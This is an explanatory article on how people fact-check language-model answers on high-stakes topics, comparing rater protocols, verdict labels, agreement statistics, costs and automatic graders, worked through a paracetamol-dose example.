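# Human fact-checking of language-model claims on high-stakes topics: methods, failure modes and limits

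## What is human fact-checking of a language model, and what are the verdicts used for?

Human fact-checking of a language model means having people research whether the model's statements are true. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, write fluently whether or not the content is correct. The companies that build them pay people, often contractors who work through outsourcing firms or online platforms, to check samples of their output. Academic researchers recruit students and professional annotators for the same job.

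In 2023, contractors were rating answers from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that they judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes with deadlines as short as three minutes. One example in their instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To check a daily dose in three minutes, a contractor with no medical training would have to find a page that gives the dose, decide whether to trust it, check that it covers the same condition and sort of patient, and enter a judgement. Google told the contractors to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said that rating helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check.

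Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. That may well be true, but the same instructions asked raters to check that answers contained nothing inaccurate. Google's raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors on Gemini could later no longer skip questions outside their expertise, such as a niche question in cardiology.

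A rater is a person whom a company or research team pays or recruits to judge a model's output. A crowd rater has no special training, while an expert rater works in the relevant field. A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself, so "lisinopril treats high blood pressure, and adults usually start on 10 mg a day" contains two. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 11.3 claims per answer in 170 chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media.

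A verdict is the label a rater gives a claim. The possible verdicts vary by project. In the Google DeepMind experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or "doesn't require attribution". Niwa and colleagues asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

Researchers score raters against gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct. These usually come from people with more training or from a larger group of people, but they are still human judgements and can be wrong. The DeepMind researchers took their gold labels from high-quality raters, then tested crowd raters from the recruitment platform Prolific, whom they had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. An automatic grader is a language model, often with web search, that gives verdicts in place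 of a person. DeepMind's version split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence on each, selected quotations, reasoned from them and rated both the claims and the sentence.

### True, supported and complete

A claim is supported when a given source backs it, even if the source is wrong and the claim is false. Raters work from sources, so most verdicts of "accurate" mean that a source supports the claim and the rater decided to trust that source. In the Japanese study, one chatbot answered that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The annotators refuted the claim using a page stating that the service is free. Niwa and colleagues had limited the evidence to 1,397 web domains, such as government sites and newspapers, that outside institutions had vetted in some way. They also set a reference date for every verdict, because a true claim about who runs a company, for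 example, can become false within months.

Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on which source the rater uses. For the human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators judged claims from biographies against web search results and, separately, against Wikipedia passages. The same claim can get a different verdict from each source. *GroundedGEO* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI-generated search rankings, has a separate label for claims that rest only on the claimant's own word. Of the 370 claims that people labelled, 91 received this label, and only 13 were labelled as supported by an independent source. If raters had been limited to "supported" and "unsupported", neither label would have shown what kind of evidence those 91 claims had.

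A claim that lacks support is not necessarily false. In the Japanese study, 29% of claims ended as "not enough information", although the annotators nearly always had candidate pages to read.

Some harmful answers contain no false claims. An answer about lisinopril could give the usual starting dose correctly but leave out that the drug can injure a fetus. A rater who checks the answer claim by claim would mark every statement accurate. To catch the omission, someone has to ask what a good answer should have included. That takes knowledge of the subject, and a search based on the answer's text may not turn up the missing information.

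### Which topics are high-stakes

A high-stakes topic is one on which a false answer can harm people's health, finances, legal position, safety or civic decisions. The best-known working definition comes from web search. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for contractors who grade its search results, has a separate category for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics. The 11 September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, according to *Explaining YMYL* (Rijo, 2026).

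A topic belongs in the category if it is dangerous in itself, like self-harm or violent extremism, or if it could become dangerous when the information is wrong. Google's examples of the second kind include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake and who can vote. Raters consider possible harm to health or safety, to financial security, and to government, civics and society, as well as any other harm to people. Law is not a separate heading, so legal questions, such as the qualifications for a driving licence, fall under the others, although the 2013 definition explicitly listed legal information, according to Rijo.

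Google treats the category as a spectrum. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in it, a weather forecast may, and a list of music award winners does not. News about ongoing violence also belongs, but news about a car accident is borderline because small errors in it are unlikely to hurt anyone later. In doubtful cases, Google has raters ask whether a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and whether most people would be content to ask their friends.

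Google wrote these rules for web pages, but they also fit chatbot answers well. AI laboratories make a similar distinction when they test models separately on prompts about medicine, law and finance, as OpenAI did for *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Beyond ordinary accuracy, Google requires content on YMYL topics to agree with established expert consensus, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. This gives raters without expertise something to look for, but it helps them much less where experts disagree.

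### How researchers score a rater

Suppose a rater checks 100 claims, of which 20 are false according to the gold labels. The counts below are invented.

| | Gold label: false | Gold label: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater marks the claim false | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Rater accepts the claim | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 8 false claims that the rater accepted are missed errors, which some papers call false positives. The 4 true claims that the rater marked false are false alarms. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the rater marked false, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Agreement is the share of claims on which two judges give the same verdict. The rater's verdict matches the gold label on 88 of the 100 claims (12 false and 76 true), so agreement is 88%.

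Those last two figures describe the same work, but the higher one makes it look better than it is. Most claims in a typical answer are true, so a person who accepts every claim without checking will agree with the gold labels most of the time. In this table, that person would score 80% and find no errors. The table's 20% share of false claims is realistic, since 21% of the claims that annotators in the Japanese study could decide were false.

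Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both judges assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The rater marks 16% of claims "false", and 20% are "false" in the gold labels. By chance, the two sets of labels would match on "false" for 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% of claims and on "true" for 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2%, so p_e is 0.704. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The person who accepts everything would get 0.

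The same raw agreement can go with very different kappas. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from the peer review of scientific papers, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. That is 90.3%, hardly more than in the invented table, but kappa was 0.87. Peerify uses four labels, and the two published figures imply chance agreement of only about 25%. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows that the labels are correct, since two judges who trust the same mistaken web page will agree perfectly.

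### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts are used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to write answers that people rate highly. Raters pick the best of two or more answers to the same question, or give each a score. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, so that it can score answers no person has read. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters' opinions therefore affect the finished chatbot only through the reward model, which may be part of what Google meant when it told Alba that ratings do not directly affect its models' output.

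Accuracy is often only one criterion in such a rating. The Bard contractors also weighed how specific, fresh and coherent an answer was. In their instructions, a sample answer to the question of who Michael Jackson is dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google told raters to treat the mistake as minor. That is sensible for a film's release date, but raters have to make the same kind of judgment about a dose or a filing deadline, where they may not know which details are minor.

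Human verdicts are also used to check automatic graders, mainly because human fact-checking is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 per chatbot answer at 11.3 claims per answer. That is too expensive for checking millions of answers, so developers use an automatic grader for most of them and have people label a sample for comparison.

The value of such a comparison depends on what the people had to do. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators marked 400 short answers against the reference answers in existing datasets, so they only had to judge whether two answers matched. Their kappa with each other was 0.95, and the grader's kappas with them were 0.97 and 0.93. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims for factuality and agreed on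 only 73%. The grader agreed with one of them on 76.5% and with the other on 77%, which the paper takes as support for using it. That seems generous, because a grader can agree this often with such annotators without being reliable. The students disagreed on 54 claims, and if each of those was either true or false, one of the two students was wrong about it.

A verdict lasts longer when it is part of the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing systems. Niwa and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,913 claims, each labelled by three professional annotators. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", and a majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted". The override is reasonable because an annotator who has found evidence knows something that the others do not, but it also means that a gold label, the final verdict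 in the answer key, can rest on one person's reading of one page. Two more people relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the gold label on 94% of them. They could see the original passage, so this test measures how well the first annotators read their evidence more than whether they found the right evidence.

Finally, verdicts are used to calculate published error rates, either directly or through a grader that people have checked. These rates depend a good deal on what is counted. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for its 2025 GPT-5 models, reports that 12.7% of claims from the older model o3 were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for o3 was therefore nearly three times its successor's when counting incorrect claims, but more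 than four times when counting responses with a major incorrect claim. The count of responses also requires a person or grader to decide which errors are major.

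## How does a rater check a claim, step by step?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a headache, and it answers: "Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever. Adults can safely take up to 4 grams of it a day. It is the best painkiller to keep at home." A rater decides which statements to check, splits them into claims, looks for evidence, judges its source and chooses a label. Research teams have written different rules for each step, and the verdict on the dose depends on which rules the rater follows.

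Four protocols, or sets of written rules, cover most of the choices. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), under which raters judge whether a given document supports an answer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had freelancers check each fact in chatbot-written biographies against Wikipedia. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed procedure, with eight steps from splitting an answer to rewriting it, and applies it to 94 ChatGPT answers. The crowd raters in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* judged single sentences using whatever they could find online.

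### Choosing and splitting the statements

The last sentence of the paracetamol answer, about "the best painkiller to keep at home", is an opinion. Wang and colleagues had annotators sort statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions, and everything else. The annotators checked only factual claims that go beyond common knowledge, so they would skip this sentence. DeepMind's raters would have had to judge it, because their instructions counted an opinion or recommendation as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held.

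Adding a number can make a vague claim checkable. Niwa and colleagues had annotators label a claim "unevaluable" if it used a relative term such as "many" or "excessive" with no standard of comparison. "Adults can take a lot of paracetamol" would get that label, but a rater could check the claim if it said "up to 4 grams a day" instead of "a lot".

Choosing which statements to check usually removes few of them. In Factcheck-Bench, 661 of the 678 claims were worth checking. Wang and colleagues lost more by dropping 16 whole answers, seven of them because they described a procedure. Claim-by-claim checking cannot catch a procedure whose steps are each correct but in the wrong order. First-aid instructions and directions for filing a legal appeal are procedures too, so this gap matters on high-stakes topics.

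Raters then split the remaining sentences. Min and colleagues split them into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, made the first split, and people corrected it, merging facts in 34% of cases and dividing them further in 18%.

The first sentence about paracetamol splits easily into one claim about pain and one about fever. The dose sentence is harder to split because it contains an amount, a period, a group of people and a judgement about safety, and none of these means much without the others. Wang and colleagues told annotators not to split too much and to keep pieces together when they depend strongly on each other.

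Keeping them together has a drawback, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua*. If a claim about France's population also includes the year and the territories covered, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. Their system stores the core statement and its qualifiers separately and scores each part. The paracetamol claim could get one point each for the core statement, the amount and the period, so a chatbot that wrote "40 grams a day" would still get two points out of three. Such partial credit is fair for a population figure, but it would be badly misleading for a dose, where a wrong amount can kill someone.

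### Restoring lost context

Once the dose sentence stands alone, "it" no longer refers to anything, so the rater has to put "paracetamol" back. Wang and colleagues had annotators replace pronouns with the names of the people, things or events they stood for. Rashkin and colleagues left sentences as they were and showed raters the preceding conversation. Raters first said whether they understood the answer, and only then saw the source document. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters could otherwise use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer.

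Replacing a claim's pronouns is easier than adding the other context it needs. If the user had mentioned weighing 45 kg or drinking heavily, the claim to check would be that this person can safely take 4 grams, and the right verdict could change. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), added context can change the verdict by leading the search to different evidence or by changing how the same evidence bears on the claim. The paper proposes checking a claim both with and without its full context and comparing the verdicts. This is a sensible test for a sample of claims, though it roughly doubles the work.

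### Searching for and against the claim

In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) tells adults that they can take one or two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times in 24 hours, a maximum of 4 grams, with at least four hours between doses. The British National Formulary, the standard reference for prescribers, gives the same maximum. It adds that ordinary doses may harm some people, particularly those who weigh less than 50 kg or have other risk factors for liver damage.

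Americans call the drug acetaminophen, so a search for "paracetamol" may miss much of the American guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also puts the adult maximum at 4,000 mg a day from all products combined. But the directions on Extra Strength Tylenol, a leading American brand, set a limit of six 500 mg caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours unless a doctor advises otherwise. The label also has a warning about severe liver damage above 4,000 mg a day, or in people who have three or more alcoholic drinks every day while using the product.

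The official limits therefore agree, and the lower figure comes from a manufacturer. The exceptions matter more than this difference, because people with liver disease, heavy drinkers and very light adults may need a lower dose or a doctor's advice. Anyone who also takes a cold remedy containing the drug has to count that dose too. A more careful answer would be that most healthy adults of at least 50 kg can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours from all products together, in doses of no more than 1 gram at least four hours apart.

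A rater has to search separately for evidence against the claim, for example for liver injury at 4 grams a day. *Aminotransferase Elevations in Healthy Adults Receiving 4 Grams of Acetaminophen Daily* (Watkins, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which healthy volunteers took that dose for two weeks, some of them with an opioid. Depending on the group, 31% to 44% developed levels of a liver enzyme more than three times the upper limit of normal. Raised enzymes do not by themselves mean lasting liver damage, so a rater needs some medical knowledge to decide whether this result contradicts "safely".

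Few raters would see all of this evidence, because most protocols restrict the search:

- Under AIS, raters do not search at all. They receive a document and judge the answer against it.
- Min and colleagues limited raters to the English Wikipedia. When they later checked 30 unsupported facts about little-known people against the whole web, they found support for three.
- *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gave annotators up to ten search results and barred them from searching further or using their own knowledge.
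- In the Japanese study by Niwa and colleagues, annotators read up to ten pages in a fixed order and stopped as soon as they could decide. The researchers had removed PDF files, since reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much.

Stopping at the first decisive page saves time, but a rater who opens the NHS page first won't see the Tylenol label. Leaving out PDFs could also matter in medicine, where regulators often publish detailed drug information in that format.

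Wang and colleagues allowed the widest search. Software collected five passages for each claim, and annotators searched by hand when these were not enough, which happened for 222 of the 661 claims (about a third). Of the 3,305 passages the software collected, 2,057 were irrelevant to the claim.

### Judging the sources

Professional fact-checkers often judge a website by lateral reading, which means opening other pages soon after arriving on the site to learn who runs it and what others know about them. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The College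 is a much smaller group that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples, but its name and website look just as respectable.

The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the two organisations, and all ten judged the Academy more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and most of the students preferred the College. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study its design, references and tone, all of which its owner controls.

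This is good evidence that fact-checkers read laterally and that the method works on sites whose owners hide their purpose. It is weaker evidence about checking drug doses, because the study had only ten fact-checkers and a few tasks, and because a rater who opens the NHS website already knows who runs it, so the difficulty is in interpreting the content.

Lateral reading still helps with the Tylenol label. A rater who checks its history will find that the manufacturer, McNeil, cut the maximum daily dose from 4,000 to 3,000 mg in 2011 to reduce accidental overdoses. The lower limit leaves a margin for people who miscount or also take another product with the same ingredient. The change does not mean that McNeil had found 4,000 mg toxic for healthy adults, so the label contradicts the chatbot's claim less than it first appears to.

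Several protocols do not allow this kind of research. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, since a separate task would cover that. Niwa and colleagues had already vetted the domains on their list, and annotators could use only the page itself, not the pages it linked to. In contrast, Wang and colleagues had annotators record whether each source was reliable, and DeepMind's raters had to judge sources because only "reputable" evidence could count against a claim.

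### Choosing a verdict

Protocols differ in how raters should label a claim when they find no evidence for it. Min and colleagues used "not supported" both for facts that Wikipedia contradicts and for facts that it does not mention. DeepMind's instructions counted a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. If a chatbot lists a side effect of paracetamol that is too obscure for Wikipedia, the claim would fail under the Wikipedia rule and could pass under DeepMind's, whether the side effect is real or invented. DeepMind's scale also included "unsupported", so raters could reasonably label a claim with no evidence for or against it as either accurate or unsupported.

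A third option is to let the rater leave the question open. Niwa and colleagues used "not enough information" for this, but made an exception for claims that something has not happened. If a chatbot wrote that no Japanese agency had announced a certain measure, and none of the candidate pages mentioned one, annotators marked the claim as supported. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, dropped its neutral label because that label caused most of the disagreements between annotators. Forcing a choice between "factual" and "non-factual" may well raise agreement, but some claims will remain undecidable.

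Protocols also differ in how closely the claim must match the evidence. Under AIS, the rater asks whether one could accurately put "according to the document" in front of the answer. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a chatbot says the New York subway opened in late 1904, but the document gives only the year. The correct rating is "not fully attributable" because of the word "late". An answer also fails if it leaves out important context from the source.

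No one in these studies rated the paracetamol claim. The table shows the verdicts that their rules would probably produce.

| Protocol | Evidence | Probable verdict on "up to 4 grams a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, with the NHS page as the source | Maximum of eight 500 mg tablets, with cautions for some people | Attributable, unless the rater considers the missing cautions important context |
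| Rashkin and colleagues, with the Tylenol label as the source | Directions that stop at 3,000 mg | Not fully attributable |
| Min and colleagues | Wikipedia, whose article has given the maximum as 3 to 4 grams | Supported, or not supported on a strict reading |
| Wang and colleagues | NHS and FDA for the claim, Tylenol label against it | True |
| DeepMind | Anything reputable that the rater finds online | Accurate, or disputed if the rater finds the label or the 2006 trial |

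The verdict in the fourth row is "true" because of a rule for conflicting evidence. Wang and colleagues had annotators weigh the number and reliability of the sources on each side, and correct the claim only if the case against it was stronger. If the two sides were equally strong, the chatbot's wording stayed. For a claim about a dose, one could argue that annotators should correct the wording when the evidence is tied.

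The last row shows how scoring can change a rater's verdict. To calculate accuracy, the DeepMind researchers counted "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution" as "inaccurate". Their gold raters chose between "accurate" and "inaccurate". If the gold raters had marked the 4-gram claim "accurate", a crowd rater who found the conflicting label and chose "disputed" would have been scored as wrong, while one who read only the NHS page would have been scored as right.

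### From claims to a whole answer

Suppose the rater accepts the claims about pain and fever but rejects the one about the dose. FActScore is the share of an answer's facts that are supported, so this answer would score 2 out of 3, or 67%. Under AIS, one unsupported part makes the whole answer fail. DeepMind's raters applied the same rule to each sentence, so they would mark the first sentence accurate and the dose sentence inaccurate. In Wang and colleagues' method, the annotator would correct the dose with as few changes as possible and then put the answer back together.

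An average is useful for comparing chatbots that make many small mistakes, but it gives every fact equal weight. It also ignores omissions, so a chatbot that wrote only "Paracetamol relieves pain" would score 100%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with the number of facts per answer and the share of unanswered questions.

How a protocol counts irrelevant facts can affect a score as much as how it counts false ones. In Min and colleagues' study, raters labelled a fact "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person the prompt asked about or merely elaborated on an unsupported fact. For Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant". The rest were unanswered prompts. The published score of 71.5% counts irrelevant facts against the chatbot. Excluding them would raise it to about 85%.

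Niwa and colleagues recorded each claim's importance separately. 25% of their claims answered the user's question directly, and 65% gave supplementary information. The 4-gram claim would be a direct answer if the user had asked how much paracetamol to take, but supplementary if they had asked what helps with a headache. Importance in this sense seems a poor guide to risk, because the user might act on the dose in either case.

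### Combining several raters

The simplest way to combine raters' judgments is a majority vote. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each answer. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), which later used AIS, had three people judge each answer and counted it as attributable if at least two said it was. The DeepMind researchers collected an average of about 5.5 crowd ratings per sentence, used the most common rating, and counted ties as "inaccurate".

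These rules can give opposite results from similar votes. If one rater finds that a page supports the 4-gram claim and two find that the evidence does not settle it, the claim fails the two-out-of-three rule but would count as "supported" under the override rule that Niwa and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues replaced voting with discussion. At each step, two annotators worked separately, then compared their results and talked until they agreed. A third person joined the discussion when they judged the evidence. Unlike a vote, discussion lets the person who found the Tylenol label show it to the other. But discussion takes longer, and a confident annotator can probably win the argument while being wrong. Min and colleagues used one rater for most of their biographies and assigned two raters to 10% of the data to measure agreement.

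Several teams also removed items that raters could not handle. Wang and colleagues discarded cases on which even three people could not agree. Under AIS, raters could flag a source that required expert knowledge (the instructions gave the example of a table of biochemical reactions), and Rashkin and colleagues left flagged items out of the scores. This is a fair way to test a rating method, but in medicine or law it could remove many of the items that people most need checked.

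Raters' preparation also varied. Rashkin and colleagues' nine full-time annotators completed a pilot of 50 to 100 items and explained every rating in writing. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and gave them a two-hour qualification test. DeepMind's crowd raters read a short tutorial and had to get every question right on a quiz. Wang and colleagues' annotators were master's and doctoral students, postdocs and professors who already knew fact-checking.

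### Time and cost

Raters spend seconds or minutes on each claim. Some of the figures below are calculated from published totals. The times for Min and colleagues are based on the assumption that pay of $15 to $25 an hour made up the whole cost of $4 per biography. The times for Wang and colleagues are the time per answer divided by an average of 7.2 claims.

| Study | What the rater judged | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
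|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | One claim | About 10 seconds | Not reported |
| Min and colleagues | One fact, against Wikipedia | About 14 to 37 seconds | $0.10 to $0.15 |
| DeepMind | One sentence, with open web search | About 2.4 minutes | Not reported |
| Niwa and colleagues | One claim, against up to ten pages | About 3 minutes | $2.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | One claim, with software support | About 2 to 4 minutes | Not reported |

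The differences mostly come from how much searching the raters did. Ten seconds is too short to search the web and read a page. The Wikipedia checks were quick partly because each biography is about one person, so a rater could settle many of its facts from one article. Niwa and colleagues paid a professional annotation company $14,632 for 294 hours of work, or about $50 an hour.

Without software to find evidence, Wang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer and more than four hours to check a 400-word one, especially when the annotator did not know the subject. With their software, checking an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes.

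Professional fact-checkers take much longer. Hassan, Adair and colleagues (2015) estimate in *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* that researching and writing a typical article about one claim takes about a day, and difficult claims can take several days. An eight-hour day is 160 times as long as the three minutes in the Japanese study. At one claim per working day, one person would need about eight years to check the 1,952 claims that the study's annotators labelled.

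The comparison is somewhat unfair to raters, since a journalist's day includes writing and editing, and journalists tend to pick claims that are hard to check. But the extra time also lets journalists do research that raters rarely get to do, such as asking the speaker for evidence, calling experts and requesting unpublished records. For the paracetamol claim, a rater can find the NHS page and confirm the maximum of eight tablets in three minutes. A fact-checker with a day could also compare the American label, find out why McNeil changed it, read the 2006 trial and ask a liver specialist whether "safely" is a fair description.

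## How often are raters right?

A rater's accuracy score is only as reliable as the gold labels behind it. In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* experiments, single crowd raters matched the gold label on 75.1% of sentences. Each gold label was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The researchers looked through some of these labels and found them very accurate, but did not report an accuracy figure.

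Mistakes in the gold labels distort a rater's score, though often not by much. Suppose 5% of the gold labels are wrong, there are only two possible verdicts, and the rater's mistakes are independent of the faulty labels. If the rater is right with probability a, the expected rate of agreement with the gold labels is 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). Agreement of 75% then means the rater is right about 78% of the time. But if the rater and the people who set the gold label trusted the same outdated web page, the rater gets credit for a mistake and the score is too high.

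### Claims with a known answer

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting the errors themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this with long AI-written research reports on subjects such as public health and environmental engineering. They altered real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification, and confirmed by hand that each change introduced an error. For the true claims, they picked narrow statements that the cited source clearly supported. These known-answer claims made up a quarter of what the annotators saw and were not marked as tests.

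The annotators, all PhD-level specialists, got 60.8% of the known-answer claims right when working alone, under conditions that favoured them. Each had published peer-reviewed work as first author in the relevant field, had proposed the research questions, and had chosen the three reports out of six that they felt most confident about. They also knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

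The specialists' 60.8% accuracy mainly reflects missed errors, because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims in the test set contained planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists gave 87 correct verdicts, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

Applying this rate to ordinary chatbot answers would be a mistake. Checking a sentence in a research report can mean reading several papers, and each specialist had 40 claims per report to get through. The researchers also modelled the planted errors on real, subtle errors by AI systems. Still, the study shows that experts can give unreliable verdicts on claims in their own field, even when the correct answer is known and can be found.

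### The automatic grader that seemed to beat people

The best-known comparison between raters and an automatic grader comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) used GPT-3.5 to split an answer into single facts, drop irrelevant ones, send queries to Google Search and judge each fact from the results. The researchers ran SAFE on 16,011 facts from the chatbot-written biographies that freelancers had already labelled for FActScore.

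SAFE gave the same label as the freelancers on 72% of the facts, as The Decoder reported. The researchers then relabelled 100 of the facts on which the two disagreed. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases, with the freelancers in 19 and with neither in five, which was possible because there were three labels: supported, not supported and irrelevant. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, against $4 for the freelancers.

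If those 100 cases were typical, and if both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of all facts and the freelancers on about 77%. Both numbers are upper limits, since nobody rechecked the 72% of facts on which they agreed.

However, Min and colleagues had told the freelancers to check facts against the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. One chatbot correctly wrote that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, but Wikipedia did not mention it. A freelancer who marked this claim "not supported" would have followed the instructions but still been counted as wrong, because Wei and colleagues used Google when they relabelled the 100 facts.

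*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more equal comparison. Three annotators with full internet access independently checked 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the gold label. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of facts, while the automatic version of FActScore, which consults a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0%. Part of that gap comes from facts such as "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which FActScore judged without the context needed to identify the film. Zhao and colleagues identify the restriction to one page as the main cause. That restriction probably also explains some of the disagreement between SAFE and the freelancers.

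Another weakness is that the people who built SAFE also decided whether it or the human raters were right, using the same search engine as SAFE. They may well have decided correctly, but many such disagreements have no clear answer. When two of the FActScore freelancers disagreed, Min and colleagues attributed only 21% of the cases to plain mistakes and found about 70% debatable. For example, readers could disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". His article has "inventor" in its title, but its text shows that the metal detector he is known for had been invented decades earlier.

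Wei and colleagues wrote that such systems could reach "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected in VentureBeat that this might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker". That is a little unfair to the freelancers, whom the FActScore team recruited as fact-checkers and tested first. But Marcus was right about the comparison, because labels that took well under a minute each are weak evidence of what a professional could do in a day.

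The study therefore showed that a cheap grader with web search could give better verdicts than quick human checks against Wikipedia. Later evidence suggests that the raters would not have matched the grader even with better access to sources. In the DeepMind study, crowd raters could search the whole web, but the automatic grader, a newer system than SAFE, still scored 87.7% to their 75.1%.

### What 75% agreement can mean

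A year after SAFE, OpenAI used a similar comparison to justify its published error rates. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a grader with web access that extracted claims from ChatGPT answers and judged them. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75%. Someone then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. OpenAI concluded that the grader was fit for use. It did not report how many claims people had checked, what training they had or who had inspected the disagreements.

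On its own, agreement of 75% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose each verdict is either "true" or "false". When the two sides disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. The average of their two accuracies is therefore 87.5% minus the share of claims that both get wrong, and agreement alone doesn't reveal that share. Each of these invented cases gives 75% agreement:

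| Grader's accuracy | People's accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 85% | 85% | 2% |
| 75% | 70% | 15% |

In the third row, the two sides are each right with probability x and make their mistakes independently, so they agree with probability x² + (1 − x)². Setting this to 0.75 gives x ≈ 0.85.

Inspecting the disagreements helps rule out some of these cases. If the inspectors are right that the grader is usually correct when it disagrees with the people, the second row is ruled out. The fourth row is still possible, because there the grader is right in 15 of every 25 disagreements but wrong about a quarter of all claims. To rule it out, someone has to recheck claims on which the grader and the people agreed, preferably with sources that neither had used. The test also could not reveal errors in claims the grader never extracted, since the people saw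 only its list.

The claims that people checked probably weren't typical of ChatGPT's answers either. People and the grader disagreed on a quarter of them, but in ordinary traffic the grader marked only 12.7% of o3's claims as incorrect. If people had flagged fewer than that in a typical sample, the two could have disagreed this often only by flagging almost entirely different claims. More likely, the sample contained more suspected errors than usual, or people had more than two verdicts to choose from. If the sample did contain more suspected errors, agreement on typical answers would be higher than 75%, but most of it would come from easy, true claims.

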